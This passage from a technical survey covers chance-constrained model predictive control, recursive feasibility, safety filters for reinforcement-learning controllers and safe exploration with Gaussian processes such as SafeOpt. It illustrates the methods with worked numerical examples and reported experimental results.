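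The test used a simulated distillation column and models fitted to 200, 500 and 1,000 noisy data points. The controller had to change the temperature at the top of the column without letting the temperature at the bottom fall below a limit. Standard MPC broke the limit often and by a large amount, while the 99% version kept to it with all three models. A fixed safety margin did not work as well, since the output still crossed the original limit even when the controller's bound was moved all the way to the target value.

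The 99% in this test is a probability over the coefficients the real column might have, given the data used to fit the model. It does not describe random variation from one step to the next, because a real column's coefficients stay the same throughout a run.

### A nominal state and an error

Most later work puts the randomness in a disturbance added at each step:

x(k+1) = F x(k) + G u(k) + w(k),

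where the matrices F and G are known. The designer splits the state into a *nominal* part z, which follows the plan as if there were no disturbance, and an error e = x − z. The input is u = v + Ke, where v is the planned input and K is a fixed feedback gain that pulls the state back towards the plan. The two parts then evolve separately:

z(k+1) = F z(k) + G v(k)

e(k+1) = (F + GK) e(k) + w(k).

The error does not depend on the plan, so the designer can work out its distribution before the system runs. Hewing and Zeilinger (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets*, describe the error with a *probabilistic reachable set*. A set R is a probabilistic reachable set of level p if an error that starts at zero lies in R with probability at least p at each later step. The controller then keeps z in a smaller set of points, those for which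 z + e is in the constraint set A for every e in R. The state is in A whenever the error is in R, so it satisfies the limits with probability at least p at each step. Replacing a chance constraint with a stricter deterministic one in this way is called *constraint tightening*.

Take the system x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where w is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and let K = −0.5. The error follows

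e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) + w(k).

Its long-run variance s² satisfies s² = 0.25 s² + 0.01, so s is about 0.115. Suppose that x must be at most 1 with probability 95% at each step. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the nominal state must stay below

1 − 1.645 × 0.115 ≈ 0.81.

If the designer knows only the mean and variance of the disturbance, Hewing and Zeilinger's construction uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. This raises the margin to 4.47 standard deviations and lowers the nominal limit to about 0.48.

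A joint constraint that keeps the risk of any violation over 20 steps below 5% is stricter. By Boole's inequality, the designer can meet it by allowing a 0.25% risk at each step, which raises the margin to 2.81 standard deviations and lowers the nominal limit to about 0.68. In this case, Boole's inequality adds little of the excess caution it is often criticized for, because the error halves at each step and violations rarely cluster. An exact calculation would raise the limit by less than 0.01, so almost all of the drop from 0.81 to 0.68 comes from the joint requirement. If the nominal state stayed at 0.81 for all 20 steps, fewer than half of runs would avoid a violation.

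In this literature, "joint" also often refers to several limits at the same step. Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015) show in *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* that dividing the risk among such limits can make a controller too cautious. In their example, x must lie between −1 and 1 with probability 95%, and the error is skewed, with a long upper tail and a minimum of −0.2. Dividing the risk in advance to give the nominal state the most room restricts that state to between −0.8 and about 0.73. This assigns the whole 5% to the upper limit, so the actual state can never cross the lower one. If the optimal operating point is near the lower limit, the controller is as cautious as a worst-case design. They prefer to fix the permitted risk for each limit separately, and note that reallocating it during operation would reduce the caution further but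 require more computation.

With nonlinear dynamics, the error generally depends on the planned path, so the two can no longer be treated separately. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) shrinks the constraint set by a radius that bounds the deviation with probability 1 − δ. Here δ is a risk of leaving the limits, not a level of confidence in data. If the bound is too cautious, the shrunken set can be empty.

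### When the next plan has no solution

MPC solves a new optimisation problem at every step, and the next problem may have no solution even if the current plan satisfies the constraints. An MPC scheme has *recursive feasibility* if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next.

In the scalar example, suppose the controller starts each plan from the measured state, with e = 0. The error after one step has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the nominal limit is 0.836 for the first predicted step. It is 0.816 for the second and approaches 0.81 for later steps. Suppose the plan puts the second step exactly at its limit. One time step later, that step is the first, so its limit has risen by 0.02, but the disturbance has also moved the planned state by 0.5w. The old plan therefore exceeds the new limit whenever w is above 0.039, which happens about 35% of the time.

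The controller can often find another plan, but limited inputs can prevent this. Suppose that v can lower the state by at most 0.1 per step. From any state above 0.936, no input brings the next nominal state down to 0.836, so the problem has no solution. If the previous plan aimed for 0.836, there is a 16% chance that a disturbance above 0.1 pushes the state past 0.936. The problem can therefore become infeasible while the state is still below its limit of 1.

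If the disturbances are bounded, designers can prevent this by making part of the calculation robust. Mark Cannon, Basil Kouvaritakis and colleagues published a scheme of this kind, based on "stochastic tubes", in 2011. Lorenzen and colleagues describe the general method, which tightens the constraint for a step far ahead by assuming the worst for every disturbance but one and using probabilities only for that one. If w in the scalar example is cut off at ±0.2, this gives a long-run nominal limit of about 0.65. A fully worst-case design gives 0.60 and a purely probabilistic one about 0.83, so the method loses most of the benefit of allowing violations.

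### Protecting only the first step

Lorenzen and colleagues recover much of that benefit by separating the two jobs that the tightened constraints had been doing. The plan uses the purely probabilistic margins, and one extra constraint on its first step takes care of recursive feasibility. The designer prepares this constraint in advance:

1. Find the states from which the planning problem has a solution, together with the first inputs that such solutions can use.
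2. Within these states, find the largest robust controlled invariant set, the kind of set that Bertsekas called R\*.
3. Require the next nominal state to lie far enough inside this set that no admissible disturbance can push the real state out of it.

A plan then exists from the next state whatever the disturbance, and the same argument applies at every step. Later steps of the plan don't have to be protected in this way, because the controller replaces them before applying them.

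From every state the system reaches, each limit holds at the next step with the required probability, and the inputs never exceed their hard limits. With one limit and a permitted risk of ε per step, a run therefore stays within the limit for N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴺ.

The method depends on a known bound on the disturbance, so it does not cover Gaussian noise unless the designer truncates its tails. Computing robust invariant sets in advance also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. In addition, the old plan may become infeasible even though another feasible plan exists, which can delay the system's return to its target. Lorenzen and colleagues let the designer cap the probability that the old plan becomes infeasible. A cap of zero recovers the older, more conservative tubes.

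The method was tested on a linear model of a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. One state variable started at 2.5 and had to be at most 2 with probability at least 80% at each subsequent step. In 10,000 simulated runs, the average violation rate over the first six steps was 20%, the maximum the constraint permits. An earlier method that used a confidence region for the disturbance had a rate of 14.4% and performed worse on the control objective because it left some of the permitted risk unused. Robust MPC never violated the limit.

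With limits on both state variables and on the input, the controller could start from a set of states 1.7 times as large as with the older tubes and 3.4 times as large as with robust MPC. Each optimisation took about four milliseconds.

### Planning from a predicted state

Gaussian noise can move the state anywhere, so no first-step constraint can cover every case. Hewing and Zeilinger let the controller choose where the nominal state starts. The plan starts from the measured state if the problem has a solution from there, and otherwise from the nominal state that the previous plan predicted for this moment. A solution always exists from the predicted state, because the rest of the old plan, extended by one step, still satisfies the tightened constraints.

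Switching between the two starts complicates the probabilities because each restart from the measured state sets the error to zero, and the error then no longer follows the linear equation. Hewing and Zeilinger proved that the limits still hold with the required probability if the reachable set is symmetric and the disturbance has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution such as a Gaussian. Under these conditions, resetting the error never lowers its probability of staying in the set, because an error centred on zero is at least as likely to stay there as one that starts elsewhere.

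The argument fails for a one-sided limit such as x ≤ 1. A negative error keeps the state away from this limit, but a reset loses that margin by letting the plan move up to the limit again. Hewing and Zeilinger found this effect in an earlier controller with a similar switching rule. On a double integrator, that controller's predictions kept the velocity above −1.2 with probability 80%, but in 500 simulated runs the rate over the first ten steps was 76.62%. A constraint that holds in every prediction can therefore fail in *closed loop*, when the controller runs and keeps replanning.

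The new controller was required to keep the velocity within a limit of 1.2 in both directions in 60% of cases and did so in 74.9%, which suggests it was somewhat overcautious. The older controller reached 71.52% but had no closed-loop guarantee. Just after a large unmodelled disturbance, the new controller satisfied the limit in 72.0% of cases, compared with 32.0% for the older one, which often kept to its backup plan even when a plan from the measured state existed.

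Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, removed the switch by always continuing the nominal state from the previous prediction. The measured state enters only the cost, so it can affect which plan is best without affecting whether a plan exists. The error is never reset, so it follows its linear equation throughout the run, and the designer knows its distribution in advance. The limits then hold at each step with the required probability for any disturbance distribution, including disturbances that are dependent over time.

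One study compared three controllers on a double integrator whose speed had to stay below 3 with at least 80% probability at each step. A second test used an actuator one-fifth as strong as in the model and added a fourth controller with a penalty for predicted violations.

| Controller | Average cost | Highest violation rate | Average cost, weak actuator | Highest violation rate, weak actuator |
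|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement does not affect the nominal plan | 10.41 | 10.3% | 130.10 | 21.7% |
| Indirect feedback | 7.76 | 8.0% | 91.22 | 19.8% |
| Restart from the measured state when feasible | 7.71 | 6.9% | 145.68 | 11.0% |
| Indirect feedback with penalty | not tested | not tested | 116.87 | 11.3% |

With a correct model, indirect feedback performs almost as well on the control objective as restarting from the measurement. With the weak actuator, it performed best on that objective, but its violation rate came close to the permitted limit, and no theorem guaranteed that the limit would hold in that case. The penalty lowered the violation rate without affecting the guarantee for the correct model.

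In a second example, four rooms must stay between 20 and 23.5 °C with 90% probability. The disturbance is the outside temperature, which changes slowly, so the hour after a cold one is usually cold too. Hewing and colleagues computed a separate margin for each hour, which was less conservative than using one margin for the whole period.

*Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) extends recursive feasibility to constraints on a measure of risk instead of a probability. For arbitrary distributions, if the problem has a solution for the mean of the initial state, it has one at every later step.

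### Planning from the measured state

The guarantee of indirect feedback is an average over all runs from the starting state, so it provides little assurance about a run that has already gone badly. In the scalar example, suppose that the nominal state is 0.81 and a series of disturbances has raised the real state to 1.10. If the plan keeps the nominal state at 0.81, the next state has a mean of 0.955 and exceeds 1 with probability about one third. The optimisation remains feasible, and the 95% guarantee still holds because this run is among the small share allowed to fail.

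Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to planning from such "fictitious" states. They argue that a low probability of a puncture, calculated before a journey, does not help a driver who now has a flat tyre. They also find it inconsistent that the methods reject a state at the start if no plan exists from it, yet accept the same state later by planning from a different one.

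The controller always plans from the measured state. When no plan satisfies the constraints, it enlarges the permitted sets by a factor γ, and a heavy penalty keeps γ as close to 1 as possible. Given the system's actual state, the chance constraints are guaranteed to hold for the enlarged sets, but for the original sets only when γ = 1.

Fiacchini and colleagues state that, under certain conditions, the expected value of γ tends to 1. With Gaussian noise this cannot be exactly true, because γ is never below 1 and a disturbance large enough to require enlargement is possible at every step. The average enlargement can still become negligible when the limits are wide compared with the noise, as they are in the paper's example.

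That example is a double integrator whose position and velocity must stay within ±40 and whose input must stay within ±10, each with probability 90%. The controller that switches between measured and predicted states cannot start from position −40 and velocity 40. The new controller can, and its mean cost over 1,000 runs was 9,999 with no bound on the first input, which it applies immediately, and 15,460 with a hard bound on that input.

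The hard bound also made the predictions unreliable. In the initial plan, the predicted probability of satisfying the state constraint at step 3 was 99%, but none of the 1,000 runs satisfied it at that step. The plan imposed the hard bound only on its first input, whereas the controller had to meet that bound each time it replanned.

When the system started well inside the limits, the new controller and the switching controller had almost the same mean cost, 2,951 and 2,956. When it started near the boundary, at position −40 and velocity 37, their mean costs were 8,584 and 11,085. Only the new controller could enlarge its constraint sets, so its lower cost alone does not show that it is the better choice when the limits matter.

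A compromise is to use the measurement in the constraints but relax them only as far as the original guarantee allows. The risk at some later step may be 30% after a bad disturbance and 1% after a good one. The original guarantee holds as long as the average of these risks is low enough. Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*, updating the predicted probabilities with all past disturbances at each step. Their method keeps the problem feasible, satisfies the original stagewise constraints in closed loop, and optimises the feedback at every step instead of fixing K in advance. It requires a linear system with Gaussian noise and cannot enforce hard input limits.

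*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) also finds that the kind of closed-loop guarantee depends on the choice of starting state.

If the inputs have hard limits and the noise is Gaussian, the designer may have to accept that the controller sometimes finds no plan. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (Joa, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli, 2023) limits the probability of finding no plan to p_f at each step, for a system whose state the controller can only estimate from noisy measurements. The controller then finds a plan at every step of a T-step task with probability at least (1 − p_f)^(T−1).

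### Feasible states and the maximal probabilistic safe set

The type of chance constraint determines how S\*(ε) relates to the set of states from which an MPC problem has a solution.

Suppose first that the plan covers the whole horizon of N steps, respects the same input limits as S\*(ε), and satisfies a joint chance constraint at level 1 − ε. The planned inputs and the gain K define a policy, u(k) = v(k) + K(x(k) − z(k)). From the current state, this policy is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, so that state belongs to S\*(ε). The feasible states therefore form an inner approximation of S\*(ε). With K = 0 the policy is an open-loop input sequence, the kind Vinod and Oishi used to build their polytopes. Feedback usually enlarges the approximation, but a single fixed gain still leaves out states from which only a more flexible policy is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

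With a stagewise constraint at the same level, feasible states can lie outside S\*(ε). Take the scalar system again, without input limits, and require x to stay between −0.196 and 0.196. The input u = −x cancels the present state, so the next state is just w, which lies in the range with probability 95%. This works at every step, so every permitted state satisfies a stagewise constraint of 95% for ever. No policy can do better than 95% at any step, however, so the best probability of staying in the range for 20 steps is

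0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

S\*(0.05) is therefore empty for this horizon, although the MPC problem has a solution from every permitted state.

A policy that keeps the whole run safe with probability 1 − ε also keeps each step safe with at least that probability. If the planner could use any policy, its stagewise feasible set would therefore contain S\*(ε), apart from borderline states. Real planners use a restricted class of policies, so in general neither set contains the other. Dividing ε among the N steps with Boole's inequality ensures that every feasible state lies in S\*(ε).

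A controller that starts inside S\*(ε) can still be unsafe, because it replaces its plan at every step. Indirect feedback solves this problem too. The error follows the same equation however the controller replans, and the nominal state always respects its tightened limits. If a sequence of sets contains the entire error trajectory with probability 1 − ε, and the designer tightens the constraints by those sets, the real state stays in A for the whole run with at least that probability. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) combines indirect feedback with such sets, built by conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates prediction regions on sampled data. The joint constraints then hold in closed loop over a finite task.

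Most of the methods above give only stagewise guarantees. Hewing and colleagues remark that requiring the error to stay in its set at all steps jointly would define "much more restrictive sets". Fiacchini and colleagues leave constraints on the whole mission to future work. This is partly because MPC is designed to minimize operating cost and often runs without a fixed end, and a joint constraint is usually impossible to meet over an infinite horizon. Later researchers computed exact optimal policies under joint constraints, and others used MPC to vet the actions of a learning controller.

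Stochastic reachability and chance-constrained MPC shared researchers more than methods. John Lygeros, one of the engineers who defined S\*(ε), also co-wrote *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (Cinquemani, Agarwal et al., 2009), published a year after the *Automatica* paper. He and his colleagues replaced hard constraints with probabilistic ones and looked for policies that make the optimisation convex. They minimised an expected cost over a finite horizon and did not set out to map the safe states.

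The tools of MPC had other origins. Schwarm and Nikolaou started from chance-constrained programming, and Hewing and Zeilinger introduced probabilistic reachable sets as a counterpart to the robust invariant sets of worst-case MPC. Hewing and Zeilinger's paper does not cite Abate and colleagues. The indirect-feedback paper of the same year cites them, along with the work of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues on diffusions, as related literature, but takes neither the recursion for S\*(ε) nor the set itself from that work.

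## Safety filters for learning controllers, from 2014

Chance-constrained MPC chooses the inputs and checks them in a single optimisation. Many robots instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm improves a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. The algorithm has to try actions whose effects it cannot yet predict, and its first policies may be useless. A *safety filter* lets it learn this way on a real machine. At each step the algorithm proposes an action, and the filter either passes it on or replaces it. An engineer can design and check the filter without knowing how the algorithm works.

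Early filters used a worst-case test to decide whether to pass on the learning controller's action. One could instead use the recursion for S\*(ε) and pass the action on if the best policy could still keep the system safe afterwards with probability at least 1 − ε.

### Free inside the set, overruled at its boundary

In 2014, Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, considered a robot whose state changes as

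dx/dt = h(x) + g(x)u + d(x).

The engineer has a model of h and g, and d(x) covers whatever that model leaves out, such as air drag. The function d is unknown but fixed, so the same state always gives the same value. Building the filter takes four steps:

1. Compare the robot's measured motion with the model's prediction, which gives values of d at the states visited so far.
2. Fit a *Gaussian process* to these values. This statistical model gives an estimate of d at every state, with a standard deviation that is small near the data and large far from them.
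3. At each state, assume that d lies within, say, two or three standard deviations of the estimate.
4. Let an imaginary opponent choose d anywhere in that range, and compute V(x), the smallest margin to the limits over the whole future when controller and opponent both play as well as they can.

The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest robust controlled invariant set inside the constraint set, which Bertsekas called R\*. While V(x) is above zero, the learner may apply any input. When V(x) reaches zero, the filter applies the input that does most to raise V in the worst case. The state moves continuously, so it cannot leave the set without first reaching the boundary, where the filter takes over.

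R\* differs from S\*(ε) because the robot's motion is not random. From a given state, a policy either keeps the robot safe or does not. The probabilities attached to the ranges for d measure confidence in the learned model, 1 − δ, not the risk ε.

The disturbance ranges may be wrong, especially where data are scarce, but safety does not require them to be right everywhere. For any α ≥ 0, the states with V(x) ≥ α also form a robust controlled invariant set, so correct ranges along the boundary of one such set are enough. When a measured disturbance falls near the edge of its range, the 2014 filter shrinks the permitted region to the current level of V. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) bases this decision on the updated probability that the ranges are correct. Ideally that probability would cover a whole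 boundary, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points jointly. In flight, the filter therefore checked only the current state, which gives a weaker, local guarantee.

Fisac and colleagues tested the filter on small four-rotor helicopters that learned to follow a changing altitude between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. In one test, the learner started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so the helicopter fell. The filter commanded full thrust near the floor and kept intervening until the learner managed to climb, after about 40 seconds. The interventions slowed learning because data collected under the filter's commands reveal little about the learner's own policy. In another test, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. The helicopter hit the ground repeatedly without the online check, but stayed out of the disturbed air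 when the check was on.

### Confidence at one state or at every state

In another flight test, the helicopter recomputed its ranges in flight from the data it collected. Fisac and colleagues set each recomputed range to contain d(x) with 95% probability at its own state. The probability that all the ranges hold can be much lower. If the errors at ten distant states were independent, all ten ranges would hold with a probability of only 60%. Stagewise and joint chance constraints differ in the same way, but over time steps instead of states.

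*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) computes a set that lies inside the true safe set with probability at least 1 − Δ, where Δ corresponds to δ. The method widens the Gaussian process's uncertainty regions by a factor β, enough that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, they contain the true dynamics at every state and input simultaneously. The method needs no prior model of the robot.

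The first test system used by Oh and colleagues has a two-dimensional velocity. For a single state and input, a 90% region needs β ≈ 2.15. Covering every point of the computational grid required β = 4.73, and an analytic bound for the whole continuous domain gave β = 6.45. The safe sets computed with these two larger values contained 74.6% and 63.0% of the true safe set, respectively. The set from an earlier method, which uses one global limit on how fast the dynamics change, contained 51.3%, even though Oh and colleagues gave that method a limit calculated from the true dynamics.

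These guarantees assume that the Gaussian process is a suitable model of the dynamics. Oh and colleagues drew the first test system from the process, so the assumption held exactly. On a second system, with polynomial dynamics, the method recovered 92.4% of the true set under one smoothness assumption and 57.0% under another.

This kind of confidence does not decrease over time. The dynamics are fixed, so if the regions contain them, the robot can stay safe for as long as it runs. Random disturbances are harder to handle because a new one occurs at every step.

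### A backup plan behind every action

The filters above need V on a grid, which limits them to a few dimensions, and their safe sets are generally empty under Gaussian noise. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) replaced the grid with an MPC problem for linear systems. Its filter changes the learner's input only as much as needed to keep a feasible path to a safe target set. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to unbounded noise and to models learned from data.

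As in chance-constrained MPC, the filter splits the state x into a nominal state z and an error, corrects the error with a feedback gain K, and keeps z within tightened limits. Each cycle then runs as follows:

1. The learner proposes an input u_L.
2. From the present nominal state, the filter searches for backup plans. A backup plan is a sequence of N nominal inputs that keeps z within the tightened limits and ends in a *terminal set*.
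3. Among these plans, the filter selects the one whose first input, v + K(x − z), is closest to u_L, and applies that input.
4. The filter moves z one step along the plan and keeps the rest as a fallback.

If a backup plan can start with the learner's action u_L, the filter applies u_L unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the input nearest to u_L that a backup plan can start with.

The terminal set ensures that the filter can always find a valid plan. Its controller keeps the nominal state inside the set forever, so the rest of the previous plan, followed by one step of that controller, is always valid. The filter minimizes the distance to the learner's proposal and uses indirect feedback, so even a very large disturbance cannot make the problem infeasible.

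A small terminal set makes the filter restrictive, since every plan must reach that set within N steps. Wabersich and colleagues therefore enlarge the terminal set during operation. They add the nominal states of earlier plans and all weighted averages of those states, because a safe continuation from each is already available.

Under this stagewise guarantee, the state lies within its limits at each step with probability at least p. This p is the probability that the bound on the model error is correct, multiplied by the probability that the accumulated noise stays within its own region at a given step. If both are 0.99, p is about 0.98. This p combines δ and ε, since roughly half of the missing 2% is the chance that the error bound is wrong throughout the run, and the other half is the risk from noise at each step.

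In the test, a simulated car had to learn to follow a winding path while staying within one metre of the road's centre line. The designers fitted a linear model to 30 seconds of driving data and chose p = 0.98, which reduced the nominal limit from 1 metre to 0.87. The largest permitted acceleration fell more sharply, from 2 to 0.44 m/s². Each backup plan covered three seconds and ended with the car at the centre of the road, pointing straight ahead. The car left the road in many of the first 30 learning episodes without the filter, but in none of them with it. At 60 steps per episode, a 98% guarantee would have allowed an average of 36 steps off the road over those 30 episodes, so the filter was cautious here. Over 100 repetitions, the filtered learner improved slightly more slowly than the unfiltered one and ended with slightly worse performance.

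### A condition on the long-run probability

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, object that a controller can keep the risk small at every instant and still accumulate a large risk. Their remedy is to control the long-run probability directly. For a diffusion, let F be the probability of staying in the constraint set over a horizon H, either under the system's ordinary controller or under the best policy. In the second case F is the continuous-time counterpart of the function V₀ that defines S\*(ε). The filter accepts only inputs for which

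expected rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε)),

where α is an increasing function such as α(y) = y. With this choice, F may fall on average while it is above 1 − ε, but at a limited rate. At 1 − ε it must not fall, and below that level it must rise. The left-hand side is linear in the input if the dynamics are, so finding the nearest acceptable input is a quick calculation.

The slow part is computing F in advance. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) estimate F by simulation for a given controller. For the best policy, they use the dynamic programming recursion, with a linear programme over sampled states. The filter therefore requires as much computation as finding S\*(ε) and is subject to sampling errors. It also needs the derivatives of F.

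Their theorem states that if F starts above 1 − ε and the condition holds at all times, the average of F over all runs never falls below 1 − ε. The horizon can recede, so that F always covers the next H seconds, or it can be fixed, so that F covers the time left until H. (The 2021 paper uses the two names the other way round.)

The theorem assumes that the condition holds at all times, but it cannot hold once the state is outside the constraint set. F is zero there and at all neighbouring states, so no input can immediately raise it as the condition requires. If noise can push the state out, the assumption fails in some runs.

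### A learned barrier inside the planner

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a guarantee over a whole episode, for a robot that starts with no model of its dynamics or of the obstacles. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. From these labels the robot learns a *control barrier function* h, which should be positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. A set of neural networks learns to predict the distribution of the next state. Every plan then has to satisfy

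E[ h(next state) ] ≥ 0.95 × h(present state)

at each of its 25 or 40 steps, with an extra margin for the predicted noise. The method thus filters whole candidate plans instead of one proposed action. It replaces the unsafe opening of a plan with a safe opening from another. After five failed searches it ignores the reward and looks for the plan with the largest safety margin.

The condition bounds the probability that, within K steps, the system leaves the region where h is positive. The bound weakens quickly as K grows because it depends on the starting margin h multiplied by 0.95ᴷ, a factor that is 0.28 for 25 steps and 0.08 for 50. In a plotted episode, the bound was close to zero for 25 steps (half a second) but rose near the walls for 40 and 50 steps. The path-following episodes last 1,000 steps, for which the factor is about 5 × 10⁻²³ and the bound is too weak to be useful. The bound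 also assumes that the learned region lies inside the true safe set and that the model's errors are smaller than the slack in the constraint.

The measured results are much better than the bound. In each of six simulated tasks, Kaypak and colleagues ran five trained policies on the same 200 episodes and recorded no violation. If the 1,000 runs per task were independent, this would show with 99% confidence that the risk is below 0.5%, but the runs share policies and episodes, so the evidence is weaker. A similar planner, with a learned safety classifier in place of the barrier, broke the limits in only one task, in 10.5% of episodes. This planner collected more reward in the three path-following tasks but reached its goal less often in the other three.

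### Renewing a guarantee at every step

A filter can issue a correct three-step guarantee at every step while the probability that the whole run is safe keeps falling. In the three-state machine, the best policy starting from the centre avoids failure with probability 97% over three steps, 93% over six, and less than 90% over nine or more.

A learner makes this worse. Suppose that the filter passes an action if the best policy afterwards would give at least a 90% chance of surviving three steps, counting the present one. At the centre, the hard input has a value of 0.936 and passes. With that input the machine either stays at the centre, with probability 0.95, or fails. If the learner always proposes the hard input, the filter never intervenes, and the probability of survival is

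0.95³ ≈ 0.857 over three steps,

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735 over six steps,

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358 over twenty steps.

Even the three-step figure is below 90%. Each test assumes that the safest policy takes over from the next step, but at that step the learner takes another risk instead.

Shortening the horizon as the run proceeds does not solve the problem. If the run lasts three steps and each test covers only the remaining steps, the hard input has values of 0.936, 0.95 and 0.95. It passes every test, but the run succeeds with probability only 0.857. This test is a discrete-time version of Wang and colleagues' condition, with a fixed horizon and α(y) = y. It holds at the centre but cannot hold in the failed state, so the average of F ends below 0.9.

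With a receding three-step horizon, no policy can keep the average of F at or above the required 0.95. The best achievable average is 0.972 at the start, 0.958 after one step and 0.945 after two.

Even when a receding guarantee holds for the controller in use, it only loosely bounds the risk of a longer run. If every window of length H is safe with probability 99%, Boole's inequality gives a lower bound of 90% on the probability that ten consecutive windows are all safe, and a bound of zero for a hundred. The stagewise guarantee of Wabersich and colleagues weakens faster. If violations were independent, only 30% of 60-step episodes would be free of them.

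### Guarantees for the whole run

With a fixed horizon, the filter can guarantee the required probability of success over the whole run if it tracks the risk already taken. Suppose again that three steps must succeed with probability at least 0.9. After one hard input, which succeeds with probability 0.95, the remaining steps must succeed with probability at least 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.947. A second hard input raises the requirement again.

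| Step | Required probability for the rest of the run | Best probability after a hard input | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.936 | pass |
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.950 | pass |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.950 | replace with gentle |

The gentle input cannot fail on the last step, so the run succeeds with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. When an action can lead to several states, the filter assigns each state its own required success probability, no higher than the best achievable from that state. The average of these requirements, weighted by the chance of reaching each state and with failure counted as zero, must be at least the current requirement.

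This bookkeeping requires the highest achievable probability of staying safe for every state and every number of remaining steps. Most filters are designed to avoid that calculation because it takes a lot of computation. A learner that takes risks early can also take less risk later. The guarantee ends with the horizon, and a second run with a new 10% risk allowance lowers the guaranteed probability of staying safe through both runs to 0.81. Splitting the 10% into three equal allowances is simpler, but each would be 3.3%, and the filter would always block the hard input at the centre.

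A learner can explore indefinitely without accumulating risk only in a region where the risk per step is zero. A filter can provide this by passing only inputs that keep the next state inside a robust invariant set for every admissible disturbance. The remaining risks are that the system fails before it reaches the set and that the disturbance bound is wrong, and neither grows with the length of the run. This approach requires a bounded disturbance, and the set is often small or may not exist. The three-state machine has no such set, since neither input can keep it from failing eventually. Some learned shields use probabilistic controlled invariant sets, which have weaker requirements, but the guaranteed probability of safety is multiplied by 1 − ε with each new horizon.

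The terminal set of Wabersich and colleagues does not remove the risk in this way, because it is invariant only for the nominal state. It guarantees that a plan exists, but noise can still push the real state past the limits at any step. Guaranteeing safety over the whole run would require a tube that contains the entire error trajectory. For a 60-step episode with a required safety probability of 98%, one-dimensional Gaussian noise and limits on both sides, dividing the risk equally among the steps would widen the safety margin from 2.3 to about 3.6 standard deviations, leaving the learner less room.

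## Exploring safely while the dynamics are unknown, from 2015

Most of the filters above start with a model, or with enough data to bound the model's errors. A robot that is new to its task may have neither. It needs data to learn which actions are safe, but it must collect that data using only actions it already knows are safe.

Most methods break this circle in the same way. The engineer supplies a *seed*, at least one action that she knows to be safe, and assumes that similar actions have similar results. The learner then repeats a loop:

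1. Put confidence bounds on the unknown quantity for every action, tight near the data and loose far from them.
2. Admit only the actions whose pessimistic bound meets the safety requirement.
3. Try the admitted action with the greatest uncertainty, and update the bounds.

Suppose an engineer wants to tune the temperature below which the heater in the room switches on, and requires a safety probability of at least 0.95. She knows that 19.75 °C meets this requirement, and assumes that moving the setting by one degree changes the safety probability by at most 0.1. Trials at 19.75 °C give an estimate of 0.99, accurate to within 0.01, so the true value is at least 0.98 and every setting within 0.3 °C also meets the requirement. Trials at 20.05 °C then give 0.985 with the same accuracy, which certifies another 0.25 °C. The expansion stops near settings with a true safety probability of 0.96, where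 the measurement error is as large as the remaining margin. It also cannot reach safe settings that lie beyond a range of unsafe ones.

The loop can be slow. Measuring a probability near 0.99 to within 0.01 (two standard errors) takes about 400 runs. If each run lasts ten hours and only one room is available, testing one setting takes more than five months.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced this problem and an algorithm called SafeOpt. The learner chooses from a finite set of decisions, such as medical therapies. Each decision x has an unknown value f(x), which the learner observes with noise, and x is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h.

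A Gaussian process fitted to the observations gives a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) for every decision. Sui and colleagues also assume that f changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is called a *Lipschitz constant*. From a decision x that is already certified, SafeOpt certifies a neighbour x′ if

ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

It then considers the certified decisions that might be the best so far, and those that could certify new decisions if their value turned out to be as high as u(x). It tries the one with the widest interval. A simpler rule, which always tries the certified decision with the highest u(x), sometimes got stuck in simulations because it neglected mediocre decisions at the edge of the certified region, and so never expanded the region past them.

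With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries only safe decisions and, after a finite number of trials, finds one whose value is within a chosen error of the best that any safe learner could reach from the seed. The best decision overall may lie outside the reachable region.

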